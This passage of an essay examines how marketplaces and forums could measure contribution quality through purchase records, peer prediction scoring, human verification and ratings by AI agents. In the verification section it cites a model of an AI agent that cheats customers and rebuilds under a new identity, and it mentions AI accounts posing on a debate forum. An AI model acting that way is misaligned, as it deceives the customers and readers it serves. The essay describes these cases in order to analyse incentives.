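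Royalties based on use would also attract people who write only for the money. They could use language models to produce thousands of plausible comments, and the royalties from a few citations would cover the cost. A site that paid royalties would therefore need better protection against fake contributions than one that gave only karma.

### Purchases, returns and repeat custom

Customers produce some evidence of quality without writing anything. A marketplace can see whether someone bought a product, sent it back or bought from the same seller again. Nosko and Tadelis's work on eBay suggests that repeat purchases reflect differences between sellers that ordinary feedback scores miss.

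Yelp may be able to collect similar evidence. In April 2026 it launched Yelp Assistant, a chatbot that lets people order food or book appointments through companies such as DoorDash and Zocdoc. If Yelp receives records of these orders, it could see that someone has ordered from the noodle restaurant six times. That person probably likes the noodles, even if they never read a review.

Knight and colleagues found that proof of a visit can also reassure readers who suspect that a machine wrote a review. But the proof shows only that the reviewer was a customer, not that the review is accurate or well written.

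To build a reviewer's reputation from sales, a site would have to connect purchases to reviews. If 5% of buyers who open Ana's review of a rice cooker before buying return the cooker, compared with 10% of other buyers, her review may have helped people it wouldn't suit to avoid it. But to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the site would need about 435 buyers in each group, and few reviews influence that many purchases. The difference may also exist because people who read reviews carefully return fewer products anyway. And people who read only the summary don't open Ana's review.

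Sellers can fake purchases, but doing so costs more than faking votes. Suppose a marketplace charges a 10% commission and shipping costs $5. A seller who secretly refunds a customer for a $20 product loses $7 plus the cost of the product, whereas vendors advertise fake Reddit votes for 2 cents each. Sellers already use such refunds to pay for fake reviews, so a "verified purchase" label doesn't exclude those reviews. Repeated purchases and low return rates are more expensive to fake, because the seller has to pay for each additional purchase.

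Much of what people write on forums, such as advice on a difficult landlord or a new diagnosis, isn't tied to a purchase, so Reddit has no return rates to judge it by.

### Scoring one report against another

A site could check raters against one another. If it simply rewards them for agreeing, someone who had a bad experience with a popular product will be tempted to praise it anyway. The news site Slashdot instead let users rate other people's ratings, but then someone has to ensure those second ratings are honest.

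*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction. Each rater reports only their own experience, and the site uses that report to calculate how likely a second rater is to give each possible rating. The first rater gets a higher score if the site assigned a high probability to the rating the second rater actually gives.

Applied to restaurants, the paper's example works as follows. A restaurant is equally likely to be good or poor. A diner has a good meal 85% of the time at a good restaurant and 45% of the time at a poor one, so a random diner has a good meal 65% of the time. Ana and Ben eat at the same restaurant separately. If Ana has a good meal, the restaurant is more likely to be good, and the chance that Ben also has a good meal rises to

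(0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.45) ÷ 0.65 = 71%.

If she has a bad meal, his chance of a good one falls to

(0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.35 = 54%.

Ana's score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that the site, using her report, gives to Ben's report.

| | Ben reports a good meal | Ben reports a bad meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports a good meal | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
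| Ana reports a bad meal | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

All the scores are negative, but the site can add the same number of points to each without changing anybody's incentives.

Now suppose Ana has had a bad meal. Ben is still slightly more likely to have had a good one, so a reward for agreement would tempt her to lie. Under peer prediction, if Ben is honest, she can expect these scores:

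- honest report: 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69
- false report of a good meal: 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75

Honesty is better. The same is true after a good meal, when Ana can expect −0.60 for an honest report and −0.67 for a false one. She doesn't have to calculate any of this herself, as long as she trusts the site to do it correctly.

The method can fail if raters collude. If Ben always reports a good meal, even after a bad one, Ana scores −0.34 by doing the same and −0.62 by reporting a bad meal, so she has no reason to be honest either. If they both always report a good meal, they also score higher than honest raters, who average −0.63. Even without an agreement, if raters get into the habit of praising everything, as employers did with freelancers, peer prediction rewards anyone who joins in.

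Larger rewards make this problem worse. Someone who reports a good meal without visiting the restaurant can expect −0.66 points if the other rater is honest. Visiting and reporting honestly earns only about 0.024 points more. If the visit takes effort worth 50 cents, a point must be worth about $21 to justify it. At that rate, two people who always praise everything would each earn about $6 more per restaurant than two honest raters. Comparing Ana with a randomly chosen stranger would make it harder for friends to coordinate, but it wouldn't stop raters in general from habitually giving praise.

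Miller and colleagues also assume that the product's quality is fixed and that the site knows the probabilities. They warn that sellers who vary their service over time could disrupt the method. The larger difficulty on a forum is that every comment would need at least two readers.

A forum could pay readers to judge comments. If it received a million new comments a day and paid two people 5 cents each per comment, it would spend $36.5 million a year, which is less than Reddit gets from Google. The forum would regain some evidence of quality, and contributors might get useful feedback, but approval from two paid readers may please them less than an upvote from somebody who read the discussion out of interest.

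### Checking that an account belongs to a human

In 2026 Reddit began asking accounts that look automated to confirm that a human runs them or to register as automated. In September it said it would exclude posts and comments from its recommendations if they came from accounts that hadn't yet complied with such a request. Most users don't get this request, so they don't need to prove anything. Reddit separately lets some businesses verify their identity and display a grey check mark, which doesn't give their posts any advantage in the feed.

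A check that an account belongs to a real person can make other evidence harder to fake, although it doesn't show that the person writes well. For example, a thousand votes mean more if they come from a thousand people. The check can also make a bad reputation harder to escape. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that can cheat its customers and start again under another name. A good reputation gives the agent's operator more to lose, but it also attracts more business, so there is more to steal. If a new identity is easy to get and the agent can rebuild its reputation quickly, reputation alone may not prevent cheating.

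The earlier trust game assumed that nobody could return under a new name. Without that assumption, cheating can pay even if buyers report a lot of it. Let R be the cost of replacing an account after a complaint with one that buyers trust equally. Cheating brings a seller with sales every month an extra $5 now, and the seller expects to pay δqR for it next month. Honesty is therefore more profitable if

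δqR > 5.

With δ at 0.9 and q at one-third, R must be above about $17. Novaknown found four-year-old Reddit accounts advertised for about 56 cents, which shows how little a replacement identity can cost, although these aren't seller accounts. If R is close to zero, the seller does better by cheating even when buyers report every case.

A check that each person can pass only once would raise R considerably. But people can sell or rent out their verified accounts, and R is then only the price of one. A verified person can also paste in text from a language model. The University of Zurich researchers who ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, for example, were human and could presumably have passed a simple check.

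Gatta and colleagues also consider deposits that an agent loses after misconduct. These increase the cost of cheating without requiring anyone's name, but they also increase the cost of honest work. A deposit might suit someone who sells phones, but it would probably discourage someone who wants to answer one question on a forum. Human checks could also discourage people who use anonymous accounts to discuss an illness or an employer, if they don't trust the site to keep their details private.

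### Ratings by AI agents

If people use AI agents to read for them, the agents could perhaps vote as well. ERC-8004 is an early test of ratings between software accounts. It is a standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain and rate other people's agents. A blockchain is a shared public record that no single company controls. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every ERC-8004 rating on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

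| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged groups with a common source. A common source doesn't prove coordination, because unrelated people might receive their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also behaved suspiciously, giving the same scores and labels to one agent after another. One account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, the 76 reviewers left an average of 387 ratings each, and many of the labels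 looked like placeholders or machine-written templates.

The system makes such behaviour easy. It blocks an agent's registered owner from rating the agent, but the owner can do so from a new account. A rating on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent, and one top rating is enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. The system also doesn't limit scores to a fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

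Some of these problems have simple fixes. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale and the median instead of the average, so that one extreme rating can't decide the result. They also suggest limiting the influence of accounts funded by the same source and asking for evidence of a payment or a completed task. But only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment agents normally use, so a strict rule would exclude nearly all of them.

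There is little sign that most of the registry's reviewers had used what they rated, so their ratings aren't evidence that AI agents are bad judges. Moltbook has the opposite problem, since its agents rarely upvote comments. Agents will provide useful votes only if somebody designs them to vote and gives them something to judge.

AI agents may be most useful as a replacement for readers' votes where they can test a contribution. A programming agent that finds an answer on Stack Overflow can run the code to see whether it solves the problem. If it reported the result, the site would have better evidence than a vote from someone who had only read the answer, and the author could see how many people the code had helped. The site would still have to stop the author from running a thousand agents to inflate the count, perhaps by accepting only one report from each paying customer of an AI company.

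Agents can contribute less to restaurant reviews. An agent that books a table for someone can confirm that the booking was real, but it has to ask the diner what the food was like.
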